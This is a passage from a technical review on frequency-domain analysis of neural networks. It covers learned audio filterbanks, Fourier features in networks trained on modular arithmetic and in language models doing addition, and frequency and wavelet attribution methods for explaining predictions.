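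### Learned filters against a fixed spectrogram

In the table, every learned bank beat the log-mel spectrogram for birds, but so did three of the four fixed banks. Anderson and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to the trainable compression. For speech, the plain log-mel spectrogram had the best AUC. Anderson and colleagues describe the fixed banks as better than the spectrogram, but their speech results do not support this.

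Other comparisons give similar results. *MelT* (2026) quotes the EfficientLEAF team's conclusion that LEAF and EfficientLEAF, its faster version, both "fail to consistently outperform a fixed mel filterbank". It reports that LEAF needs about 300 times as much computation as a mel spectrogram, and that EfficientLEAF needs 3% as much as LEAF, still about nine times as much as the spectrogram. In speech recognition, *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (2025) also reports that learned features perform worse than log-mel features, and suggests that too little variation in the training sound or less careful tuning might be responsible.

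Churchwell and colleagues compared versions of a network for recognising musical key that differed in how much they could learn. With a fixed Fourier spectrogram and hand-made filters, the network identified the right key for 64.40% of the excerpts. Learning the filters but keeping the spectrogram gave 63.25%, and replacing both with 64 comb filters gave 61.09%. When the network also had to learn the transform itself, as a free matrix with 4,097 rows and columns, accuracy fell to 40.23%, even though the network had 17 million parameters. A layer that can take inner products with any atoms does not necessarily learn the useful ones. Restricted kernels also did better at recognising speakers, where free kernels reached 94.52%, comb filters 96.18% and SincNet 98.63%.

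Some recent studies compare learned front ends mainly with each other. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) presents Gabor filters whose sharpness, the ratio of centre frequency to bandwidth, changes from moment to moment in response to the sound. This front end was more accurate than LEAF on all eight audio tasks tested, with both classifiers. On music genre classification, its accuracy was 14% to 17% higher than LEAF's in relative terms. The study did not include a fixed mel spectrogram as a baseline. Switching the adaptation off reduced accuracy on a set of environmental sounds from 64.80% to 49.75%. Because the templates change with the input even before the first nonlinearity, no single plot shows what the layer measures.

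The best family of filters also depends on the rest of the network. *Audio Spoof Detection with GaborNet* (Maciejko, 2026) compares three front ends in two networks that distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. In RawNet2, the rate was 4.131% with SincNet, 4.025% with Gabor filters and 3.807% with the full LEAF design. In the stronger network, RawGAT-ST, the order was reversed, with 1.778% for SincNet, 2.000% for Gabor filters and 2.406% for LEAF.

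Maciejko also tested front ends without the rest of the network. SincNet alone had an error rate of 50.1%, no better than guessing, and LEAF alone had 21.6%. However, the most accurate complete system used SincNet as its front end.

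## Fourier features in networks trained on arithmetic and symmetric tasks

Some arithmetic tasks have a known Fourier solution, and researchers have trained networks on them to check whether the weights match it. It is harder to interpret a resemblance to Gabor filters in networks trained on photographs or speech, because nobody knows which filters those networks should learn.

A network trained on addition modulo p receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Modulo 5, for example, 3 + 4 gives 2. Each number usually enters as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 at the number's position and zeros elsewhere. The inner product of a weight vector with a one-hot vector is a single weight, so a unit's p weights are a table of its responses to the p numbers. One can Fourier-transform this table along the number index, just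 as one Fourier-transforms a sound along time.

### Addition as rotation

The one-hot vector for a number a modulo p is an impulse at position a. Its Fourier coefficient at frequency k is e^{−2πika/p}, which has magnitude 1 and an angle proportional to a. The circular convolution of impulses at a and b is an impulse at a + b mod p. By the convolution theorem, this convolution multiplies their Fourier coefficients and so adds their angles, which means that adding b modulo p rotates each coefficient of a by an angle proportional to b.

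With p = 5 and k = 1, each step is 72 degrees, ignoring the sign. The number 3 becomes 216 degrees and 4 becomes 288 degrees. The total of 504 degrees is the same direction as 144 degrees, which stands for 2. To read off the answer, one can score every candidate c by cos(2πk(7 − c)/5):

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
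| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The first frequency is enough to find the answer, since c = 2 scores 1 and no other candidate scores more than 0.31. Adding the second frequency gives all the wrong answers the same score.

A network can compute these scores in two steps. With ω = 2πk/p, it first needs

cos ω(a + b) = cos ωa cos ωb − sin ωa sin ωb

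and the matching formula for the sine. These contain products, so this step needs a nonlinearity. The score is then the inner product of (cos ω(a + b), sin ω(a + b)) with (cos ωc, sin ωc), which an ordinary output layer can compute. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a trained network need not implement the formula literally, so researchers look for internal quantities that behave like its parts.

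### A transformer that adds modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had one attention layer followed by a hidden layer of 512 ReLU units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

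The first weight matrix turns each number into 128 values. Its Fourier transform along the number index had only six frequencies of significant size, and the later layers used five of them, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from the hidden units to the 113 output scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine at each of these five frequencies. The inner products of the hidden units' outputs with these directions were close to multiples of cos ω(a + b) and sin ω(a + b), and these multiples explained 93% to 98% of the variance of the inner products. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a quadratic expression in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the unit's variance.

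Five frequencies separate the correct answer from the wrong ones by a much larger margin than a single frequency does. Modulo 113, with one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. With these five, equally weighted, the scores are 5 and 2.59.

Nanda and colleagues then removed parts of the computation and measured the loss, the quantity that training minimises. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73.

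| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions from the hidden layer | 5.27 |

The network did worse than guessing when the ten directions were removed, and slightly better than the intact network when only those directions were kept. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

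Because Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they could also track them through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the Fourier solution grew gradually, although the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

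### When a spectrum is evidence

Any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and 56 sinusoids, just as every kernel has a frequency response. The evidence that a network uses Fourier features is therefore that a few sinusoids suffice and that removing them changes the network's behaviour.

Sparsity should also be compared with a baseline. In a list of 113 random numbers, the five strongest of the 56 frequencies carry about 30% of the energy on average, excluding the constant term. A list can also have a concentrated spectrum without being periodic. Again excluding the constant term, the straight line 0, 1, 2, …, 112 has 89% of its energy in the five lowest frequencies. The five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found range from 14 to 52, so a smooth trend can't explain them.

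Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, tested whether sinusoids are the right family of features, using a method that doesn't assume them. For each pair of inputs, the method takes the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights. It then computes the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix, each of which is a pattern over the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer that added a and b modulo 29, the leading eigenvectors came in two blocks of 56. The first block spanned nearly the same space as the sinusoids in a and in b, and the second nearly the same space as those in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the second block scored 26.5 for the sinusoids in a + b, compared with 1.8 for random vectors.

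Only the second block's match to the sinusoids is evidence of learning. The first block already matched them at the random starting weights, which Lin attributes to the structure of the matrix. The second block's match was weak at the start and grew until the end of grokking.

Networks trained on the same task can use different frequencies. Lin's network with one hidden layer used all 14, while a transformer used only two, and which two depended on the random starting weights. The training method also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that recovering 95% of a network's accuracy took an average of 6.7 of its strongest frequencies with ordinary backpropagation and 9.3 with another learning rule. It also compared the strongest frequencies with randomly chosen ones, a control that any claim about particular frequencies needs.

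### How each neuron gets its frequency

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how single-frequency neurons arise and work together. The network has 512 hidden units and adds two numbers x and y modulo 23. Each unit has an input weight θ[j] and an output weight ξ[j] for every number j. It computes σ(θ[x] + θ[y]), where σ is the nonlinearity, and adds this value times ξ[j] to the score of each candidate answer j.

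After training on all pairs, every unit's input weights formed a single sinusoid, and its output weights formed another at the same frequency. By comparison, in a random list of 23 numbers, the strongest of the 11 frequencies would carry only about 27% of the energy. The phase of the output weights was always twice the input phase φ. All 11 frequencies occurred, and within each frequency the phases were spread evenly around the circle.

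The doubled phase makes sense if we replace the ReLU with a square. With θ[j] = cos(ωj + φ), the sum of the two weights is

2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ).

Squaring it doubles the angle in the second factor. Multiplying by ξ[j] = cos(ωj + 2φ) then gives

cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos ω(x + y − j) + 2 cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

The first term in the brackets is the score we want. The other two depend on φ, so they cancel when we add up units with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues call this a majority vote.

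The factor in front doesn't cancel, and it depends on x − y, so a frequency contributes little for some pairs. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the factor is 0.65 for frequency 1 and 0.10 for frequency 2, and the total scores for c = 0 to 4 are −0.5, 0.125, 0.75, 0.125 and −0.5. The correct answer, 2, scores highest, but there are false peaks at 1 and 3, which are 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 modulo 5. He et al. prove that such peaks always appear at 2x and 2y and are lower than the true peak.

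Replacing the ReLU in the trained network supports this account. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |u| or u² in its place, but fell to about 4%, which is chance level, with u or u³. The ReLU equals (u + |u|)/2, and the linear part cancels across the phases, so only the |u| part affects the output.

The choice of frequency resembles a lottery. A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency at some strength and with some mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. While the weights are small, the frequencies do not affect one another. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in the input and output weights, and D its phase mismatch. He and colleagues derive

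dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

while D itself shrinks toward zero. Larger strengths grow faster, so a small lead turns into dominance. Take two frequencies with no mismatch and α = √2 β, one of which starts 10% stronger than the other. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, it is 11 times as strong as the other.

This derivation assumes a square nonlinearity, very small starting weights and training on all pairs. When He and colleagues held back a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, the network first memorised the training data with an impure version of the Fourier solution, and weight decay then removed the extra frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found the same single-frequency pattern in a network of 1,024 neurons that added pairs of numbers componentwise, modulo 3 in the first component and modulo 5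 in the second. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a network with only one neuron does not always learn a single frequency when trained on modular addition.

### Multiplication after reordering

A Fourier transform along the number index shows little structure in networks trained on multiplication. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reported that their weights were biased toward either cosines or sines, whereas networks trained on addition had a few dominant frequencies.

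Fourier features for modular multiplication can be hard to see when the numbers are in their usual order. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, repeating in that order. Every nonzero number is therefore a power of 2, and its exponent is called its discrete logarithm. Multiplying numbers adds their exponents modulo 4. For 3 × 4, the exponents are 3 and 2, which add to 1 modulo 4, so the answer is 2. A unit that follows one cycle of a cosine in the exponent has the weights (1, 0, −1, 0) for 1, 2, 4 and 3. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, the same weights are (1, 0, 0, −1), which no longer follow a cycle of a cosine.

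The same method works for any prime. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) explains that the nonzero numbers modulo 113 form a cycle of 112 elements under multiplication, which has its own Fourier transform. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applied this to a transformer that had learned modular multiplication perfectly. The main components of the model's first weight matrix all looked like noise with the numbers in their usual order, but several became sinusoidal when the numbers were sorted by discrete logarithm.

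Reordering could easily create false patterns, since sorting any list by size makes it smooth. Here the task fixes the order in advance, except for the choice of which number's powers to use. Changing that number only relabels the frequencies, so it can't make a spectrum sparser.

Composite moduli are harder because some multiplications cannot be undone. Modulo 15, both 4 and 14 give 12 when multiplied by 3. But the numbers that share the same greatest common divisor with the modulus can still form a group. For the divisor 3 these are 3, 6, 9 and 12, and multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, as multiplying by 1 does in ordinary arithmetic. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, sorted the first weights of a transformer trained modulo 165 into such classes and reordered each class separately. For the numbers with no common factor with 165, 8 of 79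 frequencies carried 97.0% of the energy. For the class with divisor 11, 4 of 7 frequencies carried 99.1%, which is a weaker test because any 4 of the 7 would carry 57% if the energy were spread evenly.

Scores built from these frequencies explained between 71% and 99% of the variance in the network's output scores, depending on the class. Chen, Hasan and colleagues state that this evidence is only correlational, because they did not remove or replace any frequencies.

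### The invariance theorem

Addition and multiplication are examples of groups, sets of operations that one can combine and undo. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the account of modular addition to general groups, including those in which the order of operations matters. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that symmetry alone can force weights to be Fourier atoms.

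A network is invariant to a group of operations if applying any of them to the input leaves the output unchanged. The theorem uses the group's Fourier transform, which takes inner products with the group's harmonics. If the order of the operations doesn't matter, each harmonic assigns every operation a complex number of magnitude 1, and the number for two operations combined is the product of their numbers. For circular shifts of an N-sample signal, the harmonics are the sinusoids e^{2πikn/N}. If the order matters, as with the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, some harmonics assign matrices instead of numbers.

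For circular shifts and a single unit, the proof is short:

1. The unit computes σ(⟨x, w⟩) with complex weights w. Shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so if the unit is invariant, w and its shifted copies all compute the same function.
2. Assume that two weight vectors of equal norm can compute the same function only if they differ by a factor of magnitude 1. Marchetti and colleagues call this property unitary symmetries.
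3. Each shift therefore multiplies w by such a factor, which makes w an eigenvector of the shift. As N shifts bring w back to itself, the factor is e^{2πik/N} for some k, and w is a sinusoid.

The general theorem covers any finite group. It also requires each unit's weights to be surjective, meaning that the inner product can take every possible value. For a commutative group, this only excludes weights that are all zero. Under these conditions, each unit holds one harmonic, up to a constant, but several units may hold the same one. To get the complete Fourier transform, the weights must also be orthonormal, up to an overall scale.

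Common networks only partly meet these conditions. Marchetti and colleagues prove that single units have unitary symmetries for several nonlinearities, including a sigmoid applied to the size of the inner product. For deep networks, the guarantee covers only the first layer and requires its weight vectors to be orthogonal, which is impossible for a network with 113 inputs and 512 hidden units. Marchetti and colleagues leave open whether attention fits the theory.

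The theorem also requires complex weights, whereas ordinary networks use real ones. With real weights, the factor in step 3 can only be 1 or −1, which leaves only the constant vector and the alternating vector 1, −1, 1, −1, …. For all other frequencies, a real network needs to combine several units, for example by adding the squares of a cosine unit and a sine unit. The theorem doesn't explain localised filters such as Gabor filters, because its harmonics extend over the whole input.

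Marchetti and colleagues also prove that approximate invariance and approximate orthonormality are enough to recover a group's multiplication table from the weights. They trained networks on pairs of signals related by an unknown operation and recovered the correct table for three groups, two with six elements and one with eight. Recovery usually succeeded even with noise of standard deviation 0.5 in the data. The training objective rewarded orthonormal weights, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would satisfy the assumptions of the proof.

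### Addition in language models

Language models learn numbers from text and are not designed for modular arithmetic. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. They took the scores that each layer contributed to the possible answers and Fourier-transformed them along the number index. The strongest high frequencies had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

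These periods fit decimal notation. For 15 + 93 = 108, a wave of period 10 can favour all numbers that end in 8, and a slow wave can favour numbers near 108. Together they single out the answer. To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either all slow waves or all fast ones, divided at a period of about 10, from the outputs of the attention layers, the fully connected layers, or both.

| Removed | From attention | From fully connected layers | From both |
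|---|---|---|---|
| Slow waves | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast waves | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

As expected, removing slow waves from the fully connected layers produced answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but ended in the right digit, while removing fast waves from attention produced errors smaller than 6. The model therefore relies on both bands, but because each filter removed a whole band, the experiment doesn't show that the four particular periods matter.

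The periodic structure came from pretraining on text. The same model trained on addition from random weights did not develop it and reached only 94.44% accuracy. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached 53.95% from random weights and 100% when it started with the pretrained model's number embeddings (the vectors that represent each number).

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without further training. They described the internal state for a number *a* with nine functions, which are *a* itself and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The linear term gives a line and each cosine-sine pair gives a circle, which together form a helix.

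They tested the description by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state during a run. They ran GPT-J on a different sum, a′ + b, replaced its state at a′ with the helix's description of a, and measured how much the score of a + b rose. In the best layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix and by 8.34 with the model's own state for a. It rose by 6.13 with the nine strongest principal components of the states and by 3.09 with a polynomial that had as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, so the result doesn't come merely from having nine adjustable functions.

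The helix did less well on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. On these tasks the principal components restored more of the answer, so the models must also represent numbers in ways that the helix misses. The evidence for period 100 is also weaker than for the other periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly because our number system is decimal, and a smooth trend can imitate such a slow wave.

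A peak in the spectrum doesn't guarantee a usable feature. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, other language models and classical word embeddings, but probes could recover the remainders from only some of them. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 0.1 for even numbers and −0.1 for odd ones, plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. Over 1,000 numbers, the coefficient at period 2 is about 100, while the noise contributes about 32. The spectrum has a clear peak, but the sign of the entry gives the right parity for only 54% of numbers.

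*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used probes to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts. For each period up to 150, it fitted inner products with the model's state to the sine and cosine of a + b with that period. The fits became good around layer 15, especially for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. This difference between periods suggests that the good fits weren't just due to flexible probes, which would have fitted every period well.

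### Probing and patching in prior-data fitted networks

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied both probing and patching to the same prior-data fitted networks, because a network may ignore a quantity that a probe can decode. These are transformers that learn from many synthetic datasets to predict missing values in a new dataset without further training.

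They gave seven such networks samples of a sinusoid and looked for its frequency in the internal state. A single inner product with the state, averaged over positions, recovered the frequency with an R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. One of the networks was trained only on targets generated by decision trees, which jump between constant values and contain no sinusoids. Its R² was 0.951, compared with 0.089 for the same architecture with random weights.

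Results from controls with random weights also depend strongly on the probe. In another of the networks, before training, a linear probe reached only 0.18, but a small neural network used as a probe reached 0.99. The state already depended on the input, so the frequency was present from the start, and training made it readable with an inner product.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the networks use this information by running a network on two sinusoids and copying part of the state from one run to the other. They ranked the principal components of the states by their correlation with frequency and copied only the top few. A causal effect of 1 means the prediction moves completely to the other sinusoid. In a larger version of the network trained on decision trees, copying the top 16 of 192 directions gave an effect of 0.68, with a standard deviation of 0.23 across five training runs,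 while copying 16 random directions gave 0.06.

The network thus depends on these directions. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the state contains information other than frequency, and a direction that correlates with frequency may carry some of it.

Real tables have no known frequency to rank the directions by, so the researchers ranked them by variance and copied the top 64 of 192 in TabPFN, a widely used network of this type. Copying these directions in the middle layer transferred 85% to 95% of the achievable effect for all but one pair of datasets, compared with 6% to 35% for random directions. The experiment shows that the context acts through a small part of the state on real data, but it gives no evidence that this part represents frequencies.

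## Explaining predictions in frequency and time-frequency terms

Probing and patching show what a network represents across many inputs. To explain a single prediction, researchers usually use attribution, which divides the network's output into contributions from parts of its input. For a network that takes a raw recording, those parts are samples, and scores for individual samples are hard to interpret. For example, if the network must identify the frequency of a sinusoid, no peak or trough matters more than the others, and no single sample is enough to determine the frequency.

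### From samples to coefficients

If a transform T is invertible, then x = T⁻¹(Tx) for any signal x, so we can put T and its inverse in front of a trained network without changing its outputs or retraining it. An attribution method can then divide the output among the coefficients z = Tx instead of the samples of x. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) call the inserted pair a virtual inspection layer.

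The inverse transform writes the signal as a sum of atoms, x[n] = Σ_k z_k a_k[n]. Suppose an attribution method gives each sample a relevance R[n], its share of the output, and that R[n] = x[n]c[n] for some number c[n]. The simplest such method multiplies each sample by its gradient, so c is the input-dependent template from earlier. Vielhaben and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers and splits each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Most LRP rules also give relevances of this form.

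Coefficient k supplies the part z_k a_k[n] of sample n, so it receives the same fraction of that sample's relevance. Summing over the samples gives

R_k = Σₙ (z_k a_k[n] / x[n]) R[n] = z_k Σₙ a_k[n] c[n].

This is the coefficient times the inner product of its atom with c. The total relevance does not change, because summing over k restores the signal:

Σ_k R_k = Σₙ c[n] Σ_k z_k a_k[n] = Σₙ c[n] x[n] = Σₙ R[n].

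The argument holds for any family that reconstructs the signal exactly, even a basis of random vectors, so conservation is not evidence that a family suits the network.

For the Fourier transform, write each coefficient as X[k] = r_k e^{iφ_k}, with size r_k and phase φ_k. For a real signal the imaginary parts cancel, so x[n] = (1/N) Σ_k r_k cos(2πkn/N + φ_k), and

R_k = (r_k/N) Σₙ cos(2πkn/N + φ_k) R[n]/x[n].

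Vielhaben and colleagues scale the transform and its inverse by 1/√N each, so their relevance formula should have 1/√N in front. The formula in their 2023 preprint lacks this factor and has −φ_k where it should have +φ_k. For example, a linear unit with the weights w = (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0) applied to the wave s = (0, 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1) outputs 2, and samples 1 and 3 contribute 1 each. The wave has only two nonzero Fourier coefficients, at k = 2 and its mirror image k = 6. The corrected formula gives each of them a relevance of 1, which adds up to the output of 2. The printed formula gives a total of −5.66.

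The same method works for the short-time Fourier transform. To rebuild the signal, one adds the inverse transforms of all the windows and divides each sample by the sum of the window values there, which must not be zero. This conserves the total relevance for any window and any overlap. To also conserve it within each stretch of time, the windows must be rectangular and must not overlap, but rectangular windows leak more energy into other frequencies.

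### Planted frequencies, voices and heartbeats

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method on signals of N = 2560 samples made of sinusoids and noise. Each signal contained some subset of the frequencies 5, 16, 32 and 53, counted in cycles per signal. A network with two hidden layers identified the subset correctly for 99.9% of signals with weak noise and 99.7% with strong noise. They scored each explanation by the fraction of all positive relevance that fell on the planted frequencies.

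| Explanation | Weak noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, frequencies over the whole signal | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| LRP, windows of N/2 samples | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LRP, windows of N/4 samples | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| LRP, windows of N/10 samples | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Gradient alone | 0.51 | 0.46 |

Strong noise lowered the score because some relevance went to noise above the highest planted frequency. Counting only frequencies up to 60 removed the gap between the two conditions. Short windows did badly because their frequency resolution is too coarse. A window of N/10 = 256 samples has frequencies 10 cycles apart, and all four planted frequencies fall between them. Two other methods that multiply gradients by coefficients scored the same as LRP. They don't use the misprinted formula, so the program probably used the correct one.

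In a more realistic case, a network classified a speaker's sex from raw recordings of spoken digits with 92% accuracy. In the time domain, relevance was spread almost evenly over the loud part of the recording. The frequency domain showed that the network relied on a fundamental frequency between 180 and 200 Hz and its harmonics, which is typical of female voices. Averaged over 1,500 recordings of women, the most relevant bands were 182–255 Hz and 392–487 Hz. For men, they were 99–156 Hz and two bands near the next harmonics.

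This agrees with what is known about voices, but relevance is proportional to the size of the coefficient, so the loud harmonics would receive relevance in many networks. Another network, trained on the magnitudes of the spectrum, reached 98% accuracy and relied mostly on the fundamental. The correlation between the two networks' relevances averaged only 0.43, so the explanations depend on the networks as well as the voices.

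The strongest evidence comes from a network that the researchers deliberately misled by adding pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, to every recording of a zero in its digit-recognition training data. The network then classified 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, whatever the digit, which confirmed that it relied on the noise. Its relevance scores were concentrated between 0 and 50 Hz, whereas those of a normally trained network were concentrated on the harmonics of the voice. In the sample scores, the only hint of the problem was the relevance assigned to the silence before and after the digit.

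They suspect a similar shortcut in a network that sorts heartbeats into five types. For 44.3% of the test heartbeats, the most relevant frequency was zero, which means the network relied on the signal's average rather than its shape. Subtracting the average from each recording would test this.

### Integrated gradients for coefficients

The gradient at the input describes only small changes. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x̂, often all zeros, to the input x:

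IG_i = (x_i − x̂_i) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂x_i) dt.

These scores add up to f(x) − f(x̂), a property called completeness. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2026), in *Time series saliency maps*, extend the method to coefficients, which may be complex. With g(z) = f(T⁻¹(z)), they define cross-domain integrated gradients as

IG_k = 2 ∫₀¹ Re[(∂g/∂z_k)(z_k − ẑ_k)] dt,

with the derivative taken along the line from ẑ, the coefficients of the baseline, to z. For z = p + iq, the symbol ∂/∂z stands for ½(∂/∂p − i ∂/∂q), so the 2 cancels the ½. The formula simply adds the ordinary integrated gradients of the real and imaginary parts.

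For a linear transform, a straight line between two lists of coefficients is also a straight line between two signals, so cross-domain integrated gradients equals a virtual inspection layer applied to the ordinary sample scores. Kechris and colleagues derive this for the Fourier transform, but their final formula drops a factor of 1/√N and has an extra factor of 2, so its scores sum to 2√N times the correct total. The cross-domain definition adds something new for nonlinear transforms such as the cepstrum, which takes the logarithm of a Fourier transform and then transforms back.

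### A classifier with two kernels

To compare explanations with a known mechanism, Kechris and colleagues built a classifier by hand. Its inputs are cosines, with frequencies around 1 Hz in one class and around 4 Hz in the other. It has one convolutional layer with two kernels, a low-pass and a high-pass filter, both with a cutoff at 2.5 Hz. The network then applies a ReLU and averages each channel over time.

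Suppose the input is a cos θ, where θ advances steadily with time, and a kernel has gain b at that frequency. The kernel outputs a cosine of amplitude B = ab. The ReLU keeps only the positive half of each cycle, so the average is

(1/2π) ∫ B cos θ dθ = B/π, with θ running from −π/2 to π/2.

The output is therefore ab/π, so we can find the kernel's gain if we know a. This requires a finely sampled wave, because with four samples per cycle the average lies between 0.25B and 0.35B, depending on the phase. A wave near 1 Hz gives a large output in the low-pass channel and almost none in the high-pass channel, and a wave near 4 Hz does the opposite.

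We can also attribute this output to frequencies, with silence as the baseline. If the input contains a whole number of cycles, only the coefficients at the wave's own frequency differ from the baseline's zeros, so the others get no relevance. By completeness, that frequency gets the whole output, ab/π. Kechris and colleagues repeated this with waves of many frequencies, and the scores traced out each kernel's frequency response.

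The sample scores are less helpful. The ReLU's on/off pattern for a 1 Hz wave is a square wave with average ½, whose 1 Hz part has amplitude 2/π. An ideal low-pass kernel removes the rest of it, so a sample's relevance is proportional to

cos θ (½ + (2/π) cos θ).

This is 1.14 at each peak and 0.14 at each trough. For a 4 Hz wave in an ideal high-pass channel, the relevance is proportional to |cos θ|, which is equal at peaks and troughs. Both plots repeat with the wave, but neither shows that the classifier compares frequencies with a cutoff.

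However, completeness alone guarantees the frequency result for a pure tone. If we gave a pure tone to any other network, even one that measures the time of the first peak, all of its output would also go to that tone's frequency. A mixture is a better test. For the input cos θ + cos 4θ, where θ completes one cycle per second, an ideal low-pass channel still outputs 1/π. Frequency attribution assigns 1/π to 1 Hz and nothing to 4 Hz, because the kernel blocks that part. The sample scores are now

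(cos θ + cos 4θ)(½ + (2/π) cos θ),

up to a constant, and they contain a 4 Hz ripple that has no effect on the channel.

### Faithfulness

When nobody knows a network's mechanism, researchers use removal tests like the one Kindermans and colleagues ran on image patches. They also do the reverse and keep only the highest-scoring parts. Kechris and colleagues did both with a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. The table gives the average change in the estimate, in beats per minute, when they removed or kept 3% of the features.

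| Features chosen | Removed | Kept alone |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies with the highest scores | 66.4 | 38.0 |
| Samples with the highest scores | 10.1 | 94.6 |
| Random frequencies | 8.5 | 123.7 |

A good explanation should have a large number in the first column and a small one in the second, and the frequency scores did best on both. Part of their advantage over samples comes from the signal itself. A pulse consists mainly of a few frequencies, so removing 3% of the frequencies can remove most of the signal, while removing 3% of the samples leaves it nearly intact. The random frequencies don't fully control for this, because most frequencies contain little energy. A stricter control would remove the strongest frequencies without using the network to choose them.

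In one recording, where the estimate was off by 0.93 beats per minute, the scores were highest at the true heart rate and its second harmonic. In another, where the estimate was off by 26.78 beats per minute, the scores were highest at frequencies unrelated to the heart.

One explanation of a network that detects epileptic seizures in electrical recordings from the scalp uses independent components, which aim to separate the sources mixed in the recording. Removing the highest-scoring component changed the seizure probability by 0.178 on average, while removing a random one changed it by 0.008.

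Comparisons between methods need caution. On spoken digits, Kechris and colleagues report a faithfulness score of 0.19 for their Fourier version of integrated gradients and 0.252 for ordinary integrated gradients with a virtual inspection layer, where lower is better. By their own derivation, the two methods are identical. They took the second score from another paper, so differences in set-up alone can produce a gap of this size.

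### Wavelet attribution

Attribution to wavelet coefficients can locate the relevant pattern in an image or recording, which frequency attribution cannot do. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the wavelet coefficients. To reduce noise, their Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) either averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input or integrates it along a path from a baseline. Its 2023 predecessor, WCAM, worked only on images and needed many runs of the network because it perturbed the wavelet coefficients instead of using gradients.

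Kasmi and colleagues tested the method on photographs, environmental sounds and three-dimensional medical scans. Their faithfulness score is the average probability of the class as features are added in order of importance, minus the average as they are removed in the same order. Three of the published scores do not equal this difference, so the table gives recomputed values.

| Input | Better WAM version | Best other method |
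|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.398 | 0.061 (Grad-CAM) |
| Sounds | 0.197 | 0.220 (integrated gradients) |
| Medical scans | 0.098 | 0.009 (gradient alone) |

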